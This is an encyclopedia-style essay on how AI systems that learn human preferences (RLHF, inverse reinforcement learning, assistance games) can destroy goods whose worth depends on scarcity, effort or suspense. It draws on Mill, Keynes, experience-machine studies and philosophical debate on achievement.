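# Values that depend on scarcity, effort or difficulty as a problem for AI systems that learn what people want

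## Background: machines that learn preferences, and goods that lose their worth when supplied

Value learning is artificial intelligence research on building systems that infer what people value from evidence and act on what they infer. In its most common form, preference learning, engineers fit a model to people's choices, ratings or comparisons, and the system is designed to bring about whatever the model ranks highly. Researchers chose this approach because nobody has managed to write down everything people want, and any programmer's attempt is sure to leave things out.

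Some of what people want fits badly into this scheme. A climber wants to stand on a summit, but getting there by helicopter would remove most of what made it worth wanting. The summit is a limit-dependent good, one whose worth depends on its being scarce, earned or uncertain. A system that has learned only that climbers want summits can fly them there, destroying the good, and still score well by its own measure. Whether it will do so depends a good deal on how it learned.

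### How a system learns what people want

One way is to ask people to compare things. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which they had no ready measure of success. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. People could also call the two equally good, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. From the answers they fitted a reward function, the numerical score that a learning system assigns to outcomes or courses of events and tries to make large. Write R₁ and R₂ for the total estimated reward in each clip. The model then gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

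$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent and a two-point lead gives 88. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward function until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible, while the program learns by trial and error to score highly. About an hour of human judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

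With language models, raters compare written answers instead of clips, and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Satisfying a preference here means producing an answer that the fitted reward function scores highly, which in practice is one that raters would probably pick over the alternatives. The score is a stand-in, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, calls a "surrogate objective". Comparisons determine only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The method also assumes that a single reward determines what people prefer, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) describes as a strong assumption.

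Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from how they behave instead of from judgments they give. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and works out that they want coffee. They add that the robot should then help people get coffee, not start wanting it itself. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act optimally for their goals. A common relaxation allows for mistakes by assuming only that people are more likely to choose an option the higher its expected value. In this approach, satisfying a preference means bringing about whatever the person's behaviour seems to have been aimed at.

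People's behaviour seldom shows what they wanted from it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, inferring a reward function from behaviour is an ill-posed problem, since many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a hiker walks six hours to a summit every weekend. Perhaps being on top is worth 10 points and each hour of walking subtracts 1, so the outing nets 4. Or perhaps the walking subtracts nothing and the summit is worth 4, but only to someone who got there on foot. Both accounts value the climb at 4 and staying at home at 0, so observing more weekends will not show which is right. Yet a helicopter flight to the summit would be worth 10 on the first account, more than the climb, and nothing on the second.

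The assistance game is a formal model in which a machine helps a person while uncertain about what the person wants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the person and the machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a range of guesses about θ and revises them as it watches the person, asks questions or is corrected. In this model, satisfying a preference means raising the person's actual reward, and a rater's approval is only evidence about that reward.

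*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to the building game Minecraft, as an alternative to RLHF. The player has a house in mind, the assistant does not know which house, and every correct placing or breaking of a block earns one point, whoever does it. A simulated player working alone completed 71 per cent of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80 per cent and the player needed only 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. This helps players who only want the finished house, but many people play Minecraft because they like building, and for them saving 42 actions may mean losing some of what they enjoy. The general formula can represent that preference, because its reward may depend on both parties' actions and so on who placed each block, but the reward Laidlaw and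 colleagues chose is the same whoever does the building.

All three methods rely on the concept of a "preference", which is vaguer than the mathematics suggests. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that formally a preference is just an ordering of two options. It can be read as a disposition to choose one of them, as liking one more, or as a considered judgment in its favour. These usually agree when someone chooses between bread and cheese, but a tired climber below the last slope might take a helicopter if one appeared, dislike every remaining step, and still judge that walking up is better. What a system does next will depend on which of the three it has learned. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a view "preferentist" if it holds that an AI system serves a person by satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that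 preferences are too thin a notion for this role because they leave out the reasons behind them.

### Three kinds of limit-dependent good

Reaching a summit on foot is an earned good, which means its worth depends on the person having achieved it by their own effort or skill. A helicopter passenger can stand on the same rock and see the same view, but has not climbed the mountain, however good the helicopter is.

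A place at the top of a ranking depends on scarcity. When one student comes first in a class of thirty, the school cannot also give first place to the other twenty-nine, because being first means ranking above them. Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for goods whose worth to the holder depends on how much of them others have. A machine can fly every climber to the summit, even if that did them little good, but it cannot rank every student above all the others. If it helps one student rise in the ranking, another must fall.

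The value of a mystery novel's ending depends on the reader not knowing it yet. The reader turns the pages to find out who did it, and any observer would correctly infer that the reader wants to know. But a helper that names the murderer on page 20 supplies that knowledge and spoils the next three hundred pages. The ending's value doesn't depend on whether the reader has earned it or how many other people know it.

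Many real goods are of more than one kind. A chess title is both scarce and earned, and the games that lead to it would be dull if the players knew the results beforehand.

This was a minor nuisance when help was expensive and partial. Few hikers could afford a helicopter, and a friend who gives away one clue leaves most of the puzzle intact. Nobody had to say they wanted these limits, because the limits were already there, and most of the human behaviour that machines learn from was recorded while they held. A system that supplies things cheaply and in full removes the limits, and it can do so without any sign of error. If someone asks for the answer to a puzzle, gets it at once and rates the reply as helpful, that rating becomes one more data point in favour of giving answers.

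In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) describes how much general-purpose AI might supply. Leaving politics and economics aside, everyone could have the equivalent of a whole organisation of software agents and robots, able to design bridges or cook dinner for a hundred. Russell expects land and human attention to become relatively more expensive, so abundance would remove much of the effort in life but leave some of the scarcity. Part of this has already happened. By late 2026 the leading AI models, working as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The goods most at risk of losing their worth so far are therefore those that consist in working something out.

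### Mill's question and Keynes's two classes of need

The suspicion that complete success might spoil life is older than computers. In *Autobiography*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill recalls resting all hope of happiness on the reform of society, an aim so distant that one could always make progress towards it without fully achieving it. In the autumn of 1826, Mill imagined that every change the reformers wanted had happened at that instant, and asked, "would this be a great joy and happiness to you?" The answer was "No!", and a long depression followed.

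This evidence needs some care, because Mill was by his own account already in a state in which ordinary pleasures had gone flat, and a depressed man's forecast of joy is a poor guide to what he would feel. Still, the episode bears directly on machines that learn from behaviour. Anyone watching the young Mill write and debate would have inferred, correctly, that he wanted reform above all else. But they could not have learned from his conduct what it would be worth to him to have that aim fulfilled all at once, with no further effort of his own.

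Mill then asked the same question about people in general. If the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and in physical comfort, would the pleasures of life, "being no longer kept up by struggle and privation", cease to be pleasures? He found his answer in 1828 by reading Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure that all human beings could share, that had nothing to do with struggle, and that any improvement in people's condition would only enrich. So Mill did not conclude that all good things need hardship. Only some do, and a person who goes up the mountain for Wordsworth's reasons may lose very little by taking the helicopter.

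John Maynard Keynes (1930) predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that within a hundred years the standard of life in the progressive countries would be four to eight times as high, and that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so. But he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of their fellows, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above others. Growth can satisfy absolute needs, but Keynes thought relative needs may be insatiable, for "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". On this view, an economy or a machine could multiply its output eightfold without coming any closer to satisfying relative needs.

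Keynes worried about the end of effort as well. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing forever in heaven, where there would be sweet music but she would have no part in the singing. He said that life there would be tolerable only for those who did take part. That is a claim about process value, the worth a person finds in doing something, apart from the result. His evidence was impressionistic. He pointed to the idle rich of his day, most of whom, he thought, had "failed disastrously" at living without necessary work. He expected that people would long need some work to be content, and proposed sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts.

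### How the worry entered AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Its standard cautionary tale is that of King Midas, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues retell on their first page. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and the wish ruins him. He stated his wish badly, and a cleverer listener might have asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too. The climber's wish to be on the summit has no such obvious mistake in it, because the climber does want to be there. The problem is how the climber gets there, which people rarely think to mention.

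Writers on the far future noticed this before the engineers did. In a series of posts from 2008 and 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asked what would make a future worth living in. One post was titled "High Challenge". *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the internet forum LessWrong, collects the posts and includes the objection that no challenge or fun will remain once superhuman machines take care of every need. The page's answer is that a good life has many ingredients, including challenge and learning, and that planners go wrong when they maximize only one, such as pleasure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a book on the subject, *Deep Utopia*.

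In a 2022 essay, Russell, one of the originators of the assistance game, lists "relative preferences and positional goods" among the open research problems for machines that act on behalf of more than one person. He also describes a future race of "lotus eaters", who grow feeble as machines take over running civilisation. He suggests that well-designed machines might recognise the danger and hold back. But people may choose to build machines slightly more helpful than is good for them, because exertion is tiring. If he is right, better preference learning will not be enough to prevent this decline, because the people who commission and buy these systems will press for more help.

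The alignment researcher Nate Soares states the problem most directly in *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* When Soares says that superintelligent friends could fix most of the world's troubles, people often object that a life without problems would be terrible. He answers "that's completely right" and says an AI could easily destroy the value of the future by solving everyone's problems and giving them all they ask for, in a way that drains life of joy and meaning. He guesses that a good future leaves people with real decisions, real consequences and obstacles to overcome, but ends senseless death and no longer lets a moment's lapse cause irreversible disaster.

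Soares does not say how to tell an obstacle worth keeping from a misfortune worth abolishing. He doubts that anyone could write the list today, and would rather leave the task for later than attempt it with the first powerful AI systems. A commenter on the post offers a start by separating problems people tackle for the solution from those they tackle for the problem itself. The commenter observes that cancer researchers may love their work, yet no sane person would refuse to press a button that ended cancer. The example shows that a good can depend on effort and still matter very little compared with the goal of that effort.

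By the mid-2020s, people outside specialist forums were discussing the question too. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman quotes Bill Gates wondering what purpose humans would have if they had solved hunger and disease and the world kept getting more peaceful.

Technical research has mostly not addressed this problem, and a review led from Google Research suggests one reason. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential works on training AI from human feedback, sorted them by number of citations, and kept 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two annotators read each paper. They found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87 per cent rely, explicitly or implicitly,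 on utility maximization, which means scoring outcomes and seeking the highest score.

The sample leans towards preferences because its four starting points are the study by Christiano and colleagues and three others from the same line of work. Annotators agreed about 85 per cent of the time on whether a paper equates values with preferences and 75 per cent on whether it defines values, but only about half the time on whether it treats values as fixed, so the reported 53 per cent for that last item deserves little weight. Smart and colleagues did not ask whether any paper allows for values that depend on how a result comes about. They do document the usual form of the evidence, in which a human rater, or increasingly another AI model, looks at two finished responses and picks one. A system can learn from such a choice which result somebody prefers, but not that the person would rather have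 produced the result unaided or not have seen it yet.

Anyone who wants to build or judge a better system must first work out which goods depend on limits, and whether the effort behind a result really adds to its worth. The next tasks are more technical and include interpreting behaviour, representing how a result came about, and combining preferences across people and over time. The designer then has to decide when the system should help, whether it should ever deliberately supply difficulty, and what to do about goods that lose their worth merely because an easier way to get them exists.

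## How to tell which goods depend on limits, and in what way

The value of reaching a summit, coming first in a class or reading the last page of a mystery clearly depends on limits. But a designer has to deal with thousands of goods that nobody has sorted. A system that overlooks the dependence will fly climbers to summits, while one that assumes it everywhere might leave people carrying water from a well on the grounds that the work builds character.

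Five questions do most of the sorting. Would the good be worth as much to the person if:

1. someone delivered it, once or as often as the person liked?
2. everyone had it?
3. the person knew the outcome in advance?
4. an easier way to get it existed, but the person did not use it?
5. the person believed the limit was real, and was wrong?

Clean water gets five yeses. Water from a tap is as good as water carried from a well, it is just as good when the neighbours have it too, and suspense about whether the tap will run doesn't make it better. Well water is no worse when there is a tap next door, and the water is the same even if a villager wrongly believes that the spring is drying up. A cure for a disease also gets five yeses, and if the disease is infectious, the cure is worth more to each person when everyone has it.

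The answer depends on exactly which good one asks about. The researchers who searched for the cure may miss the search, but the search is a different good from the cure. Much of the pleasure of a first mouthful of water after a walk on a hot day comes from thirst, but the value of having clean water does not.

### What a "no" can mean

A "no" shows that some limit matters, but a limit can matter in at least five ways, and a helper should treat them differently.

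Sometimes the limit is part of the good itself. On any theory of achievement, a person has to do the thing themselves for it to count as their achievement. Someone who stays at home doesn't achieve a marathon finish because the organisers post them a medal. A runner whose course was two kilometres short, and who never finds out, feels what other finishers feel but has not run a marathon. A helper can plan the training and clear the road, but can't do the running for them.

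First place in a class fails the second question, because it matters only by comparison with others. A system that gives it to whoever asks first favors that person over the other students.

The first strawberries of summer are good because they contrast with the months without any. They are just as good if a helper delivers them once as if the eater picked them, but they stop being special if the helper delivers them every day. A false belief does no harm here, since someone who has lost track of the date and thinks these are the first of the year enjoys them just as much. A helper can freely supply goods like this as long as there are periods without them, and the cause of those periods hardly matters.

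The difficulty of a pupil's arithmetic exercise is a means of building a skill. A delivered answer is worthless, as with the marathon, but the delivery question also applies to what the exercise is for. If someone could deliver fluency in arithmetic overnight, most pupils would lose very little. Only as much difficulty as teaches the skill is therefore worth keeping, and a helper should look for better means. Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* recommends a similar search when somebody claims that people want one thing merely for the sake of another. The search is for a third thing that would serve the supposed purpose even better. If people still want the effort after someone has found a better way to build the skill, they did not want it only as a means.

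Finally, a limit can be just a sign of quality. Diners infer from a restaurant's three-month waiting list that the food is good. A system that mistook the wait for something diners value would make them queue. A helpful system does best to tell them directly how good the food is, since they then have no further use for the list.

The table applies the five questions to nine goods. The answers are judgments about the usual case, and a particular person may well answer differently.

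| Good | Delivered? | Everyone has it? | Outcome known? | Easier way unused? | Limit only believed? | What the limit does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| A cured disease | Yes | Yes, or more | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Marathon finisher's medal | No | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | No | Is part of the good |
| Rare print | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Sets it apart from what others have; ties it to its history |
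| Friend's praise | No | Less | Less | Yes | No | Is part of the good; also a sign of quality |
| Crossword | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Is part of the good; also heightens the pleasure |
| Arithmetic exercise | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Builds a skill |
| First strawberries | Once, not daily | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Heightens the pleasure by contrast |
| Table at a full restaurant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signals quality to those who don't know it |

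Praise is the most mixed of these goods. It is partly evidence that the work is good, and an honest critic could provide that as well as a friend. But people also want the friend's own good opinion, which is worth having because the friend could have withheld it. A system that notices how much someone enjoys praise and quietly prompts their friends to give more makes the praise worth less in both ways. Believing that the praise is sincere does little to restore its value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* retells the philosopher Shelly Kagan's story of a businessman who dies happy, thinking that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were pretending for their own gain. His life felt exactly as it would have if they had been sincere, yet it seems to have gone worse.

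The table's column on unused easier ways shows that almost all of these goods keep their value when an easier way exists but people don't use it. For example, people still run marathons even though cars exist. In some harder cases, though, the mere existence of a shortcut does damage.

### Value that rests on history or rarity

Someone might object that a limit cannot be part of a good, because if a system reproduces an object in every detail, nothing is missing from the copy. An influential tradition in philosophy supports this objection. G. E. Moore held that what a thing is worth for its own sake depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so an exact copy must be worth just as much.

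Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983), argued that this view treats two distinctions as one. The first, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, concerns whether a thing's goodness comes from the thing itself or from outside it. The second is between ends and means. A thing can therefore be good as an end even if its goodness comes from elsewhere. Her examples include handsome china and gorgeously enamelled frying pans, which people value for their own sakes, but only if they are useful. Kagan, in *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), likewise thought it at least possible that a thing's value as an end rests partly on its relations to other things, such as being the only one of its kind.

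In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept Korsgaard's conclusion but not all of her argument. Her main case was that our desires confer value on things from outside. They reply that this concerns where value comes from, not which features of the object we value it for. A desire for a pattern might be the source of the pattern's value even if we want it only for its shape. Rarity and history make a better case, because there people value the object for its relation to things outside it. The paper's best-known example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic could say that the dress is only a means of feeling close to her. They answer that admirers don't merely find the dress useful, and they point to wilderness, which people can value for being untouched even if nobody will ever be able to visit it.

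One could defend Moore by saying that the valuable thing is the fact that an untouched wilderness exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the order backwards, since the fact is valuable only because the wilderness is. They also suspect that the defence appeals to philosophers who assume that the only proper response to value is to bring more of it about. Some things call for protecting or cherishing instead. These distinctions matter when a reward function rewards rarity itself. In other cases they may look like hair-splitting to an engineer, since the function can score the survival of a dress as easily as anything else.

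In *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, Bradford considers what follows if rarity makes a good thing better and there is always some reason to bring about more good. Printing more copies of a misprinted stamp would destroy its rarity, but one could make an existing thing rarer. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, so on these assumptions there would be some reason to destroy 649 and leave the last one unique. Bradford sees no such reason, not even a slight one that the loss of the other violins outweighs. And if rarity added only slight value, it would be hard to explain why people would go to so much greater lengths to save the last Stradivarius than to save any one of 650.

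Bradford's solution is that what matters is usually not being different but having a history that nothing new can have. A factory can make another piano, but not another piano that belonged to the late Glenn Gould. When such a property is part of what makes a thing good, its value is irreplaceable, and the reason it gives is a reason to preserve it. That reason grows stronger as the number of such things falls. Bradford suggests a curve like

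$$y = \frac{100}{x}$$

where x is the number that survive and y the strength of the reason to protect each one. At 650 violins the strength is about 0.15, at two it is 50 and for the last one it is 100. The value of each violin stays the same throughout, so nothing is gained by destroying the others. A system built on these lines would count a loss more heavily the fewer remained, and would get no credit for there being few.

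This doesn't quite cover the rare print. A collector who owns one of fifty copies, and hears that the other forty-nine have burned, may be secretly pleased. Bradford's reasons for protecting the print would apply to anyone, but the collector's pleasure is positional, because it comes from having what others lack. So a designer has to treat these two parts of the print's value separately, protecting the print for its history without assuming that the world gains when its owner's standing rises.

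### Whether all valuing needs limited time

Sorting goods by whether they depend on limits would be pointless if all of them did. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler comes close to saying that they all do. He argues that valuing something partly means giving it priority over other things when deciding how to live. People have to set priorities because their time runs out, and a person who could eventually do everything would have no need to choose. Danger, loss and the stages of a life that ends also shape much of what we care about. An immortal being would face none of this in the same form, and Scheffler doubts that it would value things in anything like our sense.

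One reply is that endless time would not remove scarcity, because an immortal still could not attend two weddings on the same afternoon. Bradford's unrepeatable histories also apply here, since someone who missed the chance to hear Gould play will never get another, however many centuries they have left. The argument also seems to fit projects and careers better than relief from pain, since an immortal with a toothache would still want it gone.

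Even if Scheffler is right, clean water and the cure stay where they are in the table, because his claim is about lives without end. He does not deny that death can be a great misfortune. Someone who lives to ninety instead of fifty because of a treatment still has plenty of reason to choose how to spend their time.

### The experience machine as a test of false belief

The column about limits that a person only believes in is the hardest to fill in, and the one that a system pursuing satisfaction is most likely to get wrong. Yudkowsky imagines someone trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a holodeck, a perfect simulated world. The person doesn't think to mention that relationships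 should be real until the AI has suggested the holodeck.

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked about such a world in 1974. His experience machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. Once inside, they forget that they chose it. In a later version, they can set a random device to provide uncertainty. The machine can therefore make people feel every limit without any actual obstacles. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. If he is right, merely believing that you have achieved something is no substitute for achieving it.

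Most people do refuse. When Dan Weijers put Nozick's 1974 version to 79 people, only 16 per cent would plug in. But about a third of those who refused disregarded the terms of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers seem no better at accepting those terms. In a study by Guido Löhr that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to do so, as did 39 per cent of the laypeople.

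A more serious doubt concerns status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then offered to swap. Only about 10 per cent accepted. If people prefer a mug just because they already have it, they may well prefer the lives they have for the same reason, and then their refusal is no evidence that they value reality. One way to check for this bias is to reverse the starting point.

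Felipe De Brigard gave students who had not studied philosophy a scenario, described in The Chronicle of Higher Education, in which a stranger tells them that their whole life so far has taken place in a machine and offers to unplug them. Of those told nothing about their real life, 54 per cent wanted to return to it. The share was 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50 per cent among those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, real or not, and he still defends a similar view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

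His numbers don't quite support that conclusion. Each group had only 24 students, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single person. The 13 per cent, sometimes cited alone as the effect of status quo bias, probably has more to do with prison. Reversing the story also makes the bias favour the machine rather than removing it. Still, if people cared only about contact with reality, far more than half should have left for Monaco.

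In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to write a version of the thought experiment in which neither option was the status quo. His 82 participants read about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5 per cent chose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. Weijers's *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018) attributes 16 points of that rise to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to the evenly divided past. Only the divided past was aimed directly at status quo bias, and it explains less than a third of the rise, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens the same bias.

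But Boris's life in the machine is also much more enjoyable, so people could choose it for him while still thinking that reality matters, only less than a great deal of pleasure. To separate the two, Rowland (2017) rewrote the story in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 participants, 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. That criticism seems too harsh, since Rowland asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness for reality in this version, so even a faint suspicion that reality matters would be enough to decide the choice. Rowland's result shows that reality matters at least somewhat to most people,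 but not how much.

Some of people's reluctance to enter an experience machine comes from their attachment to particular people. In a later survey by Weijers, 42 per cent of 140 Americans thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. He then told a separate group of 101 that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Acceptance rose to 68 per cent. The machine offered improved versions of family and friends in both surveys, so the increase apparently came from people who would otherwise have refused in order to stay with the real ones. It is not irrational to prefer real company to company one only believes is real.

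The experiments suggest that most people value a real limit or relationship more than one that exists only in their minds, but that enough pleasure can make up the difference for about half of them. The experiments don't measure this for any single good, because the machine replaces love, work and everything else at once. To find out about marathons, a designer would have to ask runners about the course that was two kilometres short.

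Status quo bias can also distort answers to the other four questions. Familiarity alone may lead people who have always lived with a limit to say that it matters. The reversal helps here too, because one can ask people who already live without the limit whether they would bring it back. Hardly anyone with running water wants to go back to fetching it from a well, but people who live near a cable car still choose to walk up the mountain.

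## How to decide whether effort makes a result worth more

People who walk up a mountain when they could take a cable car seem to think that the walk makes reaching the summit worth more. An AI system that learns from them can accept this and let them walk. Or it can treat their view as an error, like that of an investor who keeps a failing business because it has already cost so much, and urge them to take the cable car. Observing more walkers will not show which response is right, so the designer needs a view on whether effort really makes a result worth more. Philosophers have argued about that in detail only for the past decade or so.

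The simplest view is that effort adds nothing to a result's value. A cure for cancer is worth the lives it saves, whether it took forty years to find or an afternoon. The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whose work on achievement set off much of the recent debate, calls this the Simple Product View. Climbing Everest is a hard case for it. Merely being on top of a mountain has little value, so if only the product counted, climbers who could have flown there would be wasting their time.

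### Bradford's account

Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), instead defines an achievement as a process that leads to a product and is difficult for the person who does it. The product may be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a performance of a sonata. The difficulty requirement rules out processes such as an acorn's growth into an oak, which also leads to a product. It also makes achievement depend on the person, so tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

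Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort, which she considers too basic and familiar to need a definition. Only intense effort counts, because otherwise watching mindless television for long enough would be more difficult than a short, exhausting climb. If the threshold of intensity were 5 on a ten-point scale, an hour's work at 8 would add more difficulty than a thousand hours at 1, which would add none. The amount of intense effort that makes something difficult also varies with the kind of activity, and is lower for board games than for marathons.

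The person must also cause the product competently. Hasko von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford* that this means roughly having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring the product about. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain count for more, and building a robot requires more such beliefs than tying a shoe. Success need not have been likely. Bradford counts the development of penicillin as an achievement even though it involved a good deal of luck.

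Bradford explains the value of achievements with perfectionism, the theory that it is good for human beings to exercise their most characteristic capacities. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted reason among these capacities, and acting competently exercises reason. Bradford adds the will, which people exercise whenever they make an effort. She also thinks that exercising both in one activity is worth more than exercising them separately, so holding up a heavy rock for an hour and then doing easy logic puzzles for an hour would be worth less than spending two hours on something that requires both.

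Bradford's main evidence that difficulty itself adds value is a story about two novelists. Smith writes a novel with the usual mix of good and bad weeks. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, finds the writing agonising, and produces a novel exactly as good as Smith's. Bradford thinks that Jones has achieved more, and that only the difficulty could explain why. She also imagines a utopia where people get everything they need at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill. If they would still invent challenges for themselves, she argues, something about difficult activity must be worth choosing for its own sake.

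Other explanations weaken the utopia argument. People might go on choosing challenges out of habit, or because they want to use their skills and the strain is only a side effect. Bradford does not conclude that people should make life harder whenever they can. Washing clothes on a washboard would be an achievement of sorts, but most people have more valuable achievements to pursue.

### Painful essays and lucky finds

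Suppose a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under the skin before starting an essay. The pain makes the writing harder, so if difficulty adds value, the finished essay should be a greater achievement, which hardly anyone would believe. Bradford, who holds that difficulty does add value, replies that pain tends to make people less competent, and that there are plenty of other reasons not to inject oneself. But Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, points out that some writers might work just as well in pain, and for them the injection would still add value on Bradford's account.

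*Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) presents a more troubling version of the problem, adapted from a story by Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off against her will, and she manages only some middling sonnets. If she struggled harder than William did, her achievement has more of what Bradford calls essential value, the value that something has just by being an achievement. It also has more essential value than the better poems she would have written in easier circumstances. Bradford can answer that William's poems are greater in other respects, and that it is deeply impressive that Judith wrote at all.

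Hirji agrees that it is impressive, but thinks Bradford's account misses what went wrong. The difficulty of finding the right word is intrinsic to writing a sonnet, whereas housework and ridicule are extrinsic to it and kept Judith from using her gift. Hirji therefore proposes that an achievement is a process that competently causes a product and tests the limit of some valuable human capacity. The will is probably one such capacity, but so are creativity, physical ability and practical and theoretical reason. Who achieved more can then depend on which capacity is being judged. Jones achieved more than Smith as a feat of will, but the two achieved exactly as much as each other as novelists. The writer with capsaicin under the skin shows more endurance but no more talent for writing essays.

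For a machine that helps people, this distinction matters more than any other in the debate. A system built on Bradford's account would have to treat Judith's chores as adding some value to her sonnets, even if other considerations outweighed it, whereas a system built on Hirji's would do the chores and leave the sonnets to her. The drawback of Hirji's account is that it needs a list of valuable capacities and a way to tell when an activity comes near the limit of one. Hirji offers only a provisional list and admits that the limit is vague.

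Dunkle deals with needless pain differently. He holds that an achievement's value lies entirely in its difficulty, but he measures difficulty by the effort the average competitor would need, regardless of how much effort the achiever made. The average essayist does not inject capsaicin, so injecting it adds nothing to the achievement's value. If most essayists did, writing an essay would count as more difficult for all of them. Dunkle accepts that consequence because games work the same way. Hitting a double in baseball is worth something only because of the game's arbitrary rules.

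A harder case for Dunkle's account is someone who follows a dowsing rod through a desert and happens to find buried treasure. The search took great effort, but Bradford says the find was not a valuable achievement, because the method was incompetent. Dunkle does not require competence. Suppose the average treasure hunter needs 200 hours to find a typical treasure and would need 1,000 to find this one. On Dunkle's account, those extra 800 hours make the find difficult, and therefore a valuable achievement for the dowser. It would have been equally valuable if the dowser had found the treasure after ten minutes, because the account measures difficulty by the average hunter's time, not the dowser's.

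Dunkle tries to make this easier to accept with the story of Jesuina, a skilled treasure hunter who searches a part of the Pacific too large for anyone to cover in a lifetime. She makes a good plan, follows it and finds the treasure, which is very lucky but surely a great achievement. But her case doesn't show anything about the dowser, because she was competent, and Bradford already allows competent people to beat the odds. In a lecture at the University of Oxford (2024), Thomas Hurka made the missing connection more exact by requiring that whatever makes a pursuit competent must help explain why it succeeded. Jesuina's research helps explain her find, but the dowser's method involved no competence that could explain the dowser's success.

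A better example from Dunkle is Jack, an average baseball player who misjudges a pitch and swings lower than he meant to. The two errors cancel out and he hits a home run. Most people would call that an achievement, although a good part of it was luck. Years of practice enabled Jack to hit the ball at all, so perhaps he deserves some of the credit. The dowser's case matters more to a designer, because a person who asks a machine for something and gets it has also reached a goal by a route they may not understand.

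### The virtuoso

If effort is what counts, skill seems to make achievements smaller. The violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's caprices flawlessly and with no apparent effort, while an amateur struggles through them and makes mistakes. Bradford says the performance is an achievement by the standards of violinists in general but not for Heifetz, though becoming so good may have been one. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, replies that Heifetz gave the performance, so if it was not an achievement for him, it was not an achievement for anybody.

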